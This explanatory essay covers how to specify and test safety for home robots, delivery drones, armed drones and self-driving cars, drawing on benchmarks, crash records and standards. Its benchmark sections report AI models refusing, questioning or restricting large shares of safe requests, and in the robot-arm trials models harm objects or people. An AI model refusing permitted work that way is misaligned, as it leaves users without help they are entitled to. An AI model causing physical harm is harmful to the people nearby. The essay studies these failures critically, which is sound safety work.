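The park was harder to represent because existing test objects imitate adult legs. The panel made its own objects, including ones representing a five-year-old standing and squatting, a hiking pole, and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected them in most cases but missed the grill leg at least once. A robot that knocks over a grill can scatter hot embers without touching anyone. The camera also wasn't safety-rated, and the robot's only safety-rated way of detecting people was its bumper, which detects them only on contact.

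The experts stopped testing safety before the robots met the public because, they reasoned, the robots had not changed. This isn't very convincing, since the surroundings had changed. The same paper also describes the robots as continuously developed and reports that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. The panel saw the park robot turn so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly, but classed this as a matter of interaction quality, when a safety specification should have covered it.

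### Hazards that depend on context

A robot could pass all these tests and then hand a knife to a toddler, leave a pan burning or park itself across a fire exit. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls such dangers contextual hazards. Generalist robots, which are driven by a large learned model and take open-ended instructions, will meet many of them. The paper's examples include giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaving a blanket on a heater, and mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean a kitchen.

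Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, because even familiar objects can combine in new ways. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still pull the pitcher onto the floor. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask. A tester can change only the route of the cord and see whether the robot behaves differently.

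Some hazards are invisible. A hot glass looks almost exactly like a cold one, and a robot without a sense of smell may serve sour milk. Other hazards depend on what happened earlier. In another example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, starts rinsing it, and is told to wipe a pale chair. The cloth may still be dirty even if the task record is marked "cleaned," so the robot should check it or use another.

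Leaving the pan to burn is an omission. Omissions are harder to specify because at any moment a robot is leaving almost every possible action undone. The English criminal case *R v Miller* (1983) offers a useful starting point. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The court upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. A similar rule for robots would be clear enough to test. For example, a robot that turns on a hob would have to make sure the hob is turned off again, even if someone gives the robot a new task.

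It's less clear what the robot should do about a pan that somebody else left on the heat. If it were required to intervene, it would be more likely to turn off the hob under dinners that are only simmering. Requiring it to tell someone seems about right, at least while people are at home. If nobody answers and there is smoke, it should probably turn off the hob, since that is easy to reverse and the damage from a fire may not be.

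### Whose instructions count

A robot in a home will receive conflicting instructions from people, and may also receive them from written text such as a warning label or a note on the fridge. All of these reach the robot as language. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to keep safety requirements separate from tasks, and to record who set each requirement and who may change it. A homeowner could then bar the robot from one room and still let a guest send it elsewhere. If the guest asks for something from the barred room, the robot should treat this as a request it can't carry out rather than as a change to the rule.

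The elderly man who asks twice for his sleeping tablets is a harder case, because he is the person the rule protects. One reasonable specification would let him refuse a dose but not raise the maximum his doctor set. His daughter could ask for a reminder but couldn't instruct the robot to withhold medicine.

Refusing is only one of the options. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, distinguish six responses, which can all arise from a request to take something to Sam:

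- *Proceed*: the object is a wooden spoon.
- *Refuse*: the object is a carving knife, and Sam is four.
- *Clarify*: there are two Sams.
- *Constrain*: Sam is an adult, so the robot carries the knife with the blade down and offers the handle.
- *Recover*: the robot drops the knife on an empty floor and picks it up.
- *Escalate*: the knife slides under a cupboard, where a child could reach it but the robot can't, so it calls someone.

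Asking for help also has drawbacks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act for themselves, recommends judging a request for help by the delay and the burden on people as well as by the uncertainty it removes. If a robot asks about every harmless object, such as a spoon, its owner will soon say yes without listening, even when the robot asks about something dangerous, such as a knife.

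A robot that refuses to continue a task must still act safely, because it may already be holding something. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for a task that fails while the protection stays in place. For example, a robot that gives up on delivering a hot drink behaves safely if it sets the drink down away from people, but may not if it freezes with the cup over someone's lap.

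### Recognising a hazard and handling it

The first large tests of these abilities asked models questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions based on hospital injury records. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the desired answers about 90% of the time. SafeAgentBench, which Sheng Yin and colleagues published in 2024, gave planning software 750 household tasks, many of them hazardous, in a simulated home. The most cautious system refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The two tests used different systems and scenarios, but the contrast suggests that answering a question about danger is much easier than noticing danger while carrying out a task.

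In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues described ASIMOV-2.0, which added images and videos and included problems such as judging whether a box is too heavy to lift. They found that models still had trouble respecting the physical limits of the robot's body, and that smaller models or shorter thinking times typically made results worse. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2026, comes closer to testing action by checking whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

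EmbodiSafety most clearly separates recognizing a hazard from handling it. Cui and colleagues used AI-generated video to create 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 that follow a job over several frames. A model must first choose the right one of the six responses, then identify the hazard, and finally propose an action to deal with it. An answer counts as complete only if every part that applies is right.

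The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right response in 72.6% of the single-image tasks. It also identified the risk in 69.6%, but gave a complete answer in only 56.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave complete answers in 55.8%. In the longer tasks that called for precautions, Astra's proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time after it had correctly chosen the response and identified the risk. In the knife example, a robot would fail this way if it identified the blade as the danger but didn't say how it would hold the knife.

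The models rarely agreed to anything harmful, but they were excessively cautious. In the single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a request that it should have refused, and Astra did so 0.4% of the time. However, Claude Opus 5.5 refused, questioned or restricted 49.2% of the requests that were safe to carry out as given, and Astra 41.7%. At these rates, if a household made 30 such requests a day, either model would refuse, question or restrict more than ten of them.

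Training on safety examples can make models more likely to stop when a task is safe. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, which roughly doubled or tripled the share of their answers that were complete in the longer tasks, to about 25% and 27%. Both models stopped accepting harmful requests in those tasks, but they also failed to proceed in 71.9% of the safe cases.

Some of the models' errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer. When three other experts labelled a sample, their majority view matched the official response in 94.0% of the single-image cases and 91.7% of the longer ones, so disagreement doesn't explain most of the errors. A more important limitation is that the models only had to describe what they would do.

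### What happens when the model moves an arm

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used RoboRisk to test leading models by having them control a robot arm. They ran 92 tasks in simulation three times each and 13 tasks on a physical robot once each. The tasks cover harmful requests, unsafe routes, sudden events such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket, misleading written instructions, and dangers that the robot has to remember. The researchers counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

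| Model | Harm, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harm, physical | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 79.0% | 15.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 75.0% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 72.1% | 38.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 23.2% | not tested | not tested |

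Every task contains a trap, so these aren't accident rates. Each model attempted each physical task only once, so a single different outcome would change its score by almost eight percentage points. Still, the failures are basic. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had entered the basket. In one simulated run, Gemini also put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one.

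The models did worst on ordinary requests that needed a safer route, such as moving a cup past a laptop. They presumably know that spilled milk can damage electronics, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that they rarely plan for safety without an explicit policy. When the researchers supplied one and added a second model to check each task and action as the robot worked, Astra's harm rate in simulation fell to zero. On the physical robot, every model except Grok also reached zero. The researchers didn't test the policy without the checker, so it's hard to say how much the policy achieved by itself.

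With these additions, those four models safely completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks. The other two were moving a cleaver around someone's hand and handing someone a small knife. None of the four completed either, and in many runs they never attempted the necessary movement. Declining is probably the right choice for an arm with this record, but a workshop assistant that can't pass tools is of limited use. In simulation, Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks, so a good simulated score is weak evidence of how the robot will behave near a real person.

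Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, caused no harm in a smaller set of simulated tasks but safely completed only 28.2% of them. After being told that a user had a peanut allergy, it refused to put down a plate even when doing so was safe.

Speed is another gap. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to check one action, during which a person walking towards the robot would cover 32 metres. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that benchmarks still don't measure the whole delay between danger and response on physical robots. Simulators also start afresh after each attempt, so a robot that puts a phone in water never has to take it out. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, points out that such a reset doesn't show that the robot can recover from a mistake.

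### Approaching people and speaking to them

In public places, most of the people a robot meets are not using it. A rule based on time to collision, which the EU uses for cars, may protect them better than a simpler rule that keeps the robot a fixed distance away. A pedestrian 2 metres from a robot has four seconds to react if it is closing at half a metre per second, but only two-thirds of a second at 3 metres per second.

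*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) reports a trial in which ten young men each walked towards a wheeled robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The robot's software steered as if people were pushing it away. In one version the push depended on distance, and in another on time to collision. The second version did better on the researchers' safety measures. Predicting everyone's movement over the next two seconds added little, and the participants' ratings showed no significant benefit from it. The men had volunteered through a mechanical engineering department and may not react like a child or someone with a white stick, so a specification could use time to collision as a measure but shouldn't take its limits from this trial.

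Stopping abruptly can also make passers-by startle and dodge, which *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a known problem. Testers should therefore watch people's reactions as well as their distance from the robot.

Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that a robot should also need permission to begin an interaction. Many robots speak once their estimate of a person's interest passes a threshold. But someone who looks toward a robot may be on the phone or looking at something behind it. Meng and Cruz programmed a humanoid in a doorway to start with small actions that it can easily take back. It turns its head after brief eye contact and its body after sustained attention. It speaks only if the person has given it sustained attention and the estimate of their interest is high enough. The operator can make it more ready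 to start interactions in a shop or less ready in a clinic.

In one recorded encounter, the simple threshold would have made the robot speak after about 3 seconds, and the new method after about 10. Meng and Cruz have proposed a user study but not yet run it, so it is not known whether people prefer the longer wait. Their system controls only speech so far, but they want to extend it to reaching and approaching. The case for it seems stronger there, because an unwelcome touch can make a frail person fall, while an unwelcome greeting is a nuisance.

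Any such rule needs an exception for warnings. If a man on the phone is about to step backwards down a staircase, the robot should shout without waiting for him to look at it.

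## Specifying safe choices for drones

Most machines on the ground can stop and wait while someone works out what to do next, but a drone uses up its battery while it hovers and falls if it stops its motors. Wind can push it off its route or leave it without enough charge to get home. The people in most danger are underneath, and unlike the passengers in a driverless taxi, they have no part in the flight and may not know it is happening.

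A drone's specification has to cover where it comes down, what it does when its radio link fails, and how it keeps clear of other aircraft. The specification also has to limit the harm if one of those choices goes wrong.

### How hard a falling drone may hit someone

Since 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sorted small drones that fly over people into four categories. The first category is for drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Heavier drones in the second category must not injure a person as severely as a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy would. The limit in the third category is 25 foot-pounds, but those drones can't fly over open-air gatherings. Drones in the fourth category need an airworthiness certificate, as crewed aircraft do.

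Eleven foot-pounds is about 15 joules. A drone of mass *m* that falls from height *h* gains energy *mgh*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a 1-kilogram drone reaches the limit after falling about 1.5 metres. It is then moving at 5.5 metres per second, or 12 mph, and would have the same energy if it flew sideways into someone at that speed. A fall from 10 metres would give it nearly 100 joules.

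The rule limits the injury, not the drone's energy. A manufacturer can calculate the drone's energy at its highest impact speed and assume the person absorbs all of it, or use crash tests to show that the drone bends or glances off and transfers less. A parachute helps if it slows a 1-kilogram drone to 5.5 metres per second. Because the parachute needs time to open, a tester should cut the motors at the lowest height at which it is supposed to work.

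The spring calculation for factory robot arms gives a limit of about 1.6 joules for a brief blow to the chest, roughly a ninth of the drone limit. The robot limit is based on when contact starts to hurt, while the FAA aimed to prevent serious injury. A drone is also much less likely to touch a given passer-by than a robot arm is to touch the person working beside it, which may justify the higher drone limit.

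Large delivery drones can't meet either limit. Amazon's MK30 weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and passes 15 joules of kinetic energy after falling 4 centimetres. Bystanders are safe from it only if it rarely falls and avoids people when it does.

### Two drones that switched themselves off

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air at Amazon's test range in Oregon, one at 217 feet and the other four minutes later at 183 feet. Without air resistance, a fully loaded MK30 falling from 217 feet would hit the ground with about 24,000 joules of energy. The crashes injured nobody. According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the accident record, the NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

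Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story, explains how this happened. The drones used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to estimate their height. False readings caused the software to treat the drones as landed and shut down the propellers. The previous model also had two metal switches underneath that pressed in on touchdown, and its software needed two of the three sensors to agree. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The company called the story misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

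Switches alone would not guarantee safety, since they can also give false signals, as the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors did. The useful feature of the older drone was that a false signal from one sensor couldn't stop the motors.

A test to catch this fault would feed the flight software a false landing signal at 60 metres, while the air-pressure sensor and satellite positioning still show the drone high above the ground. The drone passes if its motors keep running. Engineers can run this test on a bench, without risking an aircraft, and repeat it after every software update.

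This test also works when nobody is sure what caused the sensor error. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more susceptible to rain, but the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A tester who only sprayed water at the lidar might have tested for the wrong cause.

Amazon found the fault at a closed range. But it found another altitude problem, caused by dust, only after flying in the Arizona desert, and it suspended deliveries from January to April 2025. An operational domain that listed dust would have given testers a reason to look for that problem earlier.

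### Choosing where to come down

When Amazon's MK30 drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or another aircraft, it can make what the company calls a "safe contingent landing". It changes from forward to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot. FLYING reports that Amazon tests this by simulating failures and adding complications such as fog or a blocked landing area.

The specification needs to define "clear" carefully, because flat open ground that is easy to land on may be a playground or a road. A pond would ruin the drone but probably hurt nobody, so the specification should rank it above a lawn where a child is playing. The drone also has to start looking for a landing site while it has enough charge to reject its first choice. A tester can check this by rolling a dummy into the landing area when the drone is 5 metres up, first with plenty of charge and then with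 very little.

Delivery drones have hit thin wires more than once. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden, then made a contingent landing. A year later, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), and federal regulators opened an investigation. Before deployment, testers should string cables across a mock garden at the heights the drone climbs through, some against bright sky and some against trees.

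### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses contact with its operator can return, hover or land. Hovering makes sense if the link is likely to come back in a few seconds, but the drone may be above a crowd, and waiting uses charge it might need later. Landing ends the flight quickly, but the drone might come down on a motorway. Returning is often the best choice, as long as the drone can get back.

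Wind can make it impossible for a drone to return to its starting point. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has a 10 metre per second tailwind on the way out. It covers 4 kilometres in 2 minutes 40 seconds. On the way back it makes only 5 metres per second over the ground, so the same distance takes more than 13 minutes, compared with less than four and a half in still air. A drone that always returned when it lost contact might run out of charge over somebody's house.

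A reasonable specification would let the drone wait briefly, then return only if it has enough charge to do so in the wind it has measured, with some in reserve. Otherwise it should go to the nearest landing site that the operator has checked in advance, and use its own sensors to choose a spot only if it can't reach that site. A tester can cut the link when the drone has enough charge to return in still air but not against the wind. In another trial, the tester should restore the link just before touchdown, because the operator might send the drone back up without enough charge to fly.

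The whole fleet needs a test too. If an overloaded phone network cut twenty drones off from their operators, and all of them followed the same rule, they might converge on the same depot.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Pilots of crewed aircraft can see and avoid hazards themselves, but a drone flying beyond its operator's sight needs a detect-and-avoid system. In a guide to testing these systems, the standards body ASTM International (2026) divides the job into detecting a hazard, alerting the remote pilot or the autopilot, and making the drone avoid it.

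The performance requirements are in a separate standard, F3442, whose current version is ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It covers smaller drones that meet crewed aircraft in low- and medium-risk airspace, typically below about 1,200 feet, or below 400 to 500 feet in the controlled airspace around airports.

The main measure is the risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it, over the same set of encounters. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters. If the drone never reacts, 500 end in a near-collision. With the system on, 90 do, so the risk ratio is 90/500, or 0.18. The 2020 edition allowed a maximum risk ratio of 0.18 for encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for encounters with aircraft that don't. It defined a near-collision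 as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A second ratio measured violations of a wider margin around the aircraft.

A system can make some bad choices even when its ratio is low. Of those 90 near-collisions, 60 might be ones the system failed to prevent and 30 might be new ones, in which the drone turned into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it. Both kinds count equally in the ratio, so testers should report them separately. The result also depends on which encounters the engineers simulate, and slow aircraft that broadcast their position are easier to avoid.

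The ratio compares the drone with one that doesn't react at all, not with a human pilot. Choosing a fair human comparison poses the same problem as choosing a reference driver for cars, because pilots often fail to see small aircraft. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored project, used flight tests to measure how well pilots spot other aircraft. ASTM plans to consider ASSURE's research in its next revision, according to *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*. The revision may change the ratios and is also meant to add guidance for operations in which a few pilots oversee many drones.

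### A crane that wasn't there at seven o'clock

F3442 covers encounters with crewed aircraft, so a drone that meets the standard could still fly into a building site. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon ground crew in Tolleson, Arizona, scanned the area around its depot at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstructions. A construction crew put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and Amazon's next scan was not due until around midday. At 9:49 an MK30 drone on a planned route at about 200 feet hit the crane's boom, and the drone's battery caught fire, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the investigator's records.

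The companion record on NTSB Reports shows that a second MK30 left the depot about seven minutes after that crash, flew towards the crane and hit it at 9:58. Neither collision injured anyone. The records are factual reports and give no probable cause. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle suggested "a systemic problem".

To catch the first fault, testers would have had to place a thin lattice boom on the route at the drone's normal height after the operator's scan, then fly the drone at its normal speed. The MK30 flies at about 30 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 3.7 seconds to move 15 metres to one side, so it must recognise the boom from about 110 metres away. A test with a solid wall, or at hovering speed, would have been much too easy.

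The second crash shows why the operation as a whole needs testing. Testers could make one drone stop transmitting mid-route and see whether the company still sends the next one along the same path. A simple rule to hold all launches until someone knows why contact was lost would probably have saved the second drone, though a few parcels would have been late.

### Scoring the ground and the air separately

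An operator also has to show that a planned flight is acceptable for the people below it and the aircraft around it. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, publishes a widely used method for this called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5 came out in 2024.

The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. Measures that protect those people, such as a parachute, can lower the class. The operator then finds an air risk class, based mainly on the type of airspace, which ranges from *a* (hardly any chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to *d* (a high chance). The two classes together determine an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level means stricter demands on the drone, its operator and the evidence for both.

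| Final ground risk class | Air risk *a* | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* | Air risk *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

A drone 2 metres wide with a top speed of 30 metres per second, flying over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, has a ground risk class of 6. A well-tested parachute could lower this by one point, and evidence that most people would be indoors could lower it by another, to 4. Low flight over a built-up area outside controlled airspace normally has air risk class *c*. With that air risk class, the two reductions would move the flight from level V to level IV. SORA also requires a detect-and-avoid risk ratio of at most 0.33 at class *c*.

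This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, but it reveals little about the drone's choices. Two drones of the same size and speed start with the same ground score even if, when in trouble, one looks for an empty field and the other comes straight down.

Scoring the two kinds of risk separately also hides conflicts between them. In February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's contingent landing by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). After landing, the MK30 made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical failure beforehand.

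If the cart had been a person, the drone would have avoided a collision in the air by hitting someone on the ground. Amazon's test was good because it presented both hazards at once. A specification should define which hazard takes priority. The choice is hard when the other aircraft has people on board, but when it is a small drone with nobody underneath, the MK30 should run some risk of hitting it rather than descend onto a person.

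### Flights beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, companies still need special permission for most flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Amazon's drones in Arizona flew under an exemption. The FAA published Part 108, a proposed rule for routine flights of this kind, on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the rule since 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December.

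One disputed proposal would change what counts as a safe choice in the air by requiring crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some places. It makes exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance, Ryan reports.

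A pilot can't give way to a drone she hasn't seen, and a drone 2 metres wide is hard to see from a moving cockpit. Giving drones priority in the final rule would settle who was to blame for a collision, but it wouldn't protect the pilot. So even if the rule does give them priority, testers should include aircraft that broadcast nothing and don't turn.

European rules already provide a way to authorise these flights. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, an operator normally applies to a national authority for permission and supports the application with a risk assessment, usually SORA. The EU's aviation safety agency adopted SORA version 2.5 in 2025, and Britain introduced its own version the same year. Operators of some simpler flights can instead declare that they meet a standard set of conditions. The European system is more flexible than a single rule for every flight, but authorities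 have to judge many individual applications.

### Armed drones

The makers of an armed drone intend it to harm people, so a safe choice for the drone is one that obeys the laws of war. The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects but not on civilians. The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

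Ron Arkin, the roboticist behind the "ethical governor", argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot has to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, but not perfectly, in the limited situations its designers built it for. A robot feels no fear or anger, and can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

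The evidence that soldiers break the laws of war is strong, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. Testers also lack a good baseline, because nobody has a reliable count of how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. A soldier in a simulator isn't afraid of dying, so trials would leave out the pressure that Arkin blames for many of the errors. And if drones made attacks cheaper, commanders might order more of them, so more civilians could die overall even if each attack killed fewer.

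Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey object that these judgements can't be reduced to a test. Sharkey accepts that software can help with part of proportionality, such as choosing the weapon that would do the least damage around a target. Deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths is much harder, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

The objection is convincing for close cases, where experienced commanders disagree, so a tester would have no agreed answer to mark against. It is weaker for clear cases, because practically everyone would agree that a drone must not destroy a crowded bus to kill one ordinary soldier, or shoot someone who is surrendering. A drone that fails clear cases is unfit for use, though one that passes them may still choose badly in close ones.

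Even a drone's ability to distinguish fighters from civilians, which looks more like a technical problem, is easy to overrate. Suppose a drone correctly classifies 99% of civilians and 99% of fighters, and flies over a town with 1,000 civilians and 10 fighters. It will label about 10 fighters and 10 civilians as fighters, so about half of the people it would attack are civilians. Fighters can also change their clothes or hide their weapons once they learn how the software identifies them.

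The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, takes account of this last problem. It requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link must not select new targets for itself, which a tester can check by cutting the link during an attack.

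The directive sets no pass mark for distinction or proportionality. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to follow the laws of war. This leaves proportionality to human judgment rather than a test, but depends on people having the time and information to judge each use properly.

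International rules are at an earlier stage. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an "international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the decision uses "elaborate" instead. Most governments wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should identify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which can be regulated instead. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

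## Choosing the situations and running the tests

A rule such as "never land on a person" applies in countless situations, and testers can run only a few of them. If they choose badly, a dangerous machine can pass because nobody tested it in the situation it handles worst.

### From a street to a list of scenarios

The European Commission sets out a procedure for driverless vehicles that would also suit most robots and drones. The manufacturer starts with the operational domain, listing the objects a vehicle could meet there and what each might do. For example, a car ahead may brake or turn, a pedestrian may cross on or off a marked crossing, and an animal or a shopping trolley may enter the lane.

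The manufacturer then pairs each event with acceptable responses. If another vehicle cuts in, the car may give way, slow down, stop or follow it. If an oncoming vehicle drifts over the line, the car may also move aside. The Commission's example table has no responses for animals or debris, so the manufacturer has to decide, for instance, whether the car should ever swerve for a dog.

The next step is to add conditions that make an event harder to handle, such as fog, a blocked view or a lost connection. Extreme versions become critical scenarios, and broken parts create failure scenarios. At this stage, a scenario has ranges instead of single values, such as a pedestrian walking speed of 0.5 to 3 metres per second. The manufacturer has to support the ranges with evidence such as traffic recordings and accident data, but the ranges should also include foreseeable values that nobody has recorded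 yet.

Finally, testers pick concrete cases, each with one value for every variable. They can't run every combination, since ten distances, ten walking speeds, five levels of light, four kinds of pedestrian and three road surfaces already make 6,000.

### One pedestrian, worked through

A team at the University of Michigan has published an unusually detailed example of this process. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. In one scenario, a pedestrian walking along the roadside suddenly crosses where there is no marked crossing.

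Testers fix most of the values. The lane is 3.8 metres wide, the car is 2 metres wide and drives at 5 metres per second (11 mph), and the pedestrian is half a metre across. They vary the pedestrian's speed and how far ahead of the car she is when she starts to cross.

Liu and colleagues grade each case by how hard the car must brake, using recordings of human drivers to set the boundaries. A pedestrian case is trivial if the car needs to brake at less than 0.33 metres per second squared, low risk up to 1.96, medium risk up to 3.78, and high risk up to 7.06, which is about the most a car can manage on a dry road. Cases that need harder braking are classed as infeasible.

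A simplified calculation shows how the grades are assigned. Suppose the pedestrian starts at the edge of the lane, and the car drives down the middle at 5 metres per second and takes half a second to react. She has to walk 3.4 metres to clear its path, which takes 2.4 seconds at 1.4 metres per second. The car would travel about 12 metres in that time, so it doesn't need to slow down if she starts further ahead than that. If she starts 6 metres ahead, the car travels 2.5 metres while it reacts and has 3.5 metres left in which to stop, so it must brake at 25/(2 × 3.5), or 3.6 metres per second squared.

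| Distance ahead | Slow walker (0.7 m/s) | Adult (1.4 m/s) | Running child (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8.3, infeasible | 8.3, infeasible | 8.3, infeasible |
| 5 m | 5.0, high | 5.0, high | 3.3, medium |
| 6 m | 3.6, medium | 3.6, medium | 0, trivial |
| 8 m | 2.3, medium | 2.2, medium | 0, trivial |
| 10 m | 1.7, low | 1.2, low | 0, trivial |
| 12 m | 1.3, low | 0.1, trivial | 0, trivial |
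| 20 m | 0.5, low | 0, trivial | 0, trivial |

The Michigan team leaves out the trivial and infeasible cases and samples the rest, with more cases where the risk is higher. The reasoning is that a car which passes an easy case will probably pass similar ones, but a small change can turn a pass into a collision when the case is hard. A short test table for this scenario might look like this:

| Pedestrian | Speed | Distance ahead | Safe result |
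|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.4 m/s | 10 m | Slows gently and lets her cross |
| Adult | 1.4 m/s | 5 m | Brakes hard, no contact |
| Running child | 3 m/s | 5 m | Brakes, no contact |
| Slow walker | 0.7 m/s | 20 m | Slows early and waits until she is clear |
| Adult who stays at the kerb | 0 m/s | 10 m | Carries on without hard braking |

The last row isn't in the Michigan scenario. It is there to catch a car that brakes for everyone.

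This way of grading has a serious weakness because it uses the car's own normal speed. An adult who steps out 8 metres ahead is a medium-risk case for a car travelling at 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second couldn't stop in time, so testers would class the case as infeasible and leave it out. The slower car would therefore have to pass a test that the faster car never faces. Testers could avoid this by fixing the distances before they measure the car's speed, or by scoring the speed separately.

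### Where the cases come from

Experts can work out which situations to test by asking what could go wrong. In one method, they take each part or function and ask what happens if it fails. In another, they start with an accident and work backwards to its causes. For decisions, they can use Leveson and Thomas's four kinds of unsafe command to look for what could go wrong. Experts can identify dangers that have never occurred, but they can also miss some.

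The European Commission's 2026 rules for cars that park themselves contain some good examples of test situations chosen by experts. Testers place an object just round a bend, or within the first metre of a ramp, where a car's sensors may point over it or into the ground. But the object only has to represent the smallest road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, the basic test won't include one unless the authority asks for it.

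Recorded traffic shows how people behave on the road. For a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from a public driving dataset and measured the gap and relative speed in each. Using recordings keeps testers from spending all their time on bizarre events. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Recordings are much less useful for testing rare events, and data from one country may not fit another.

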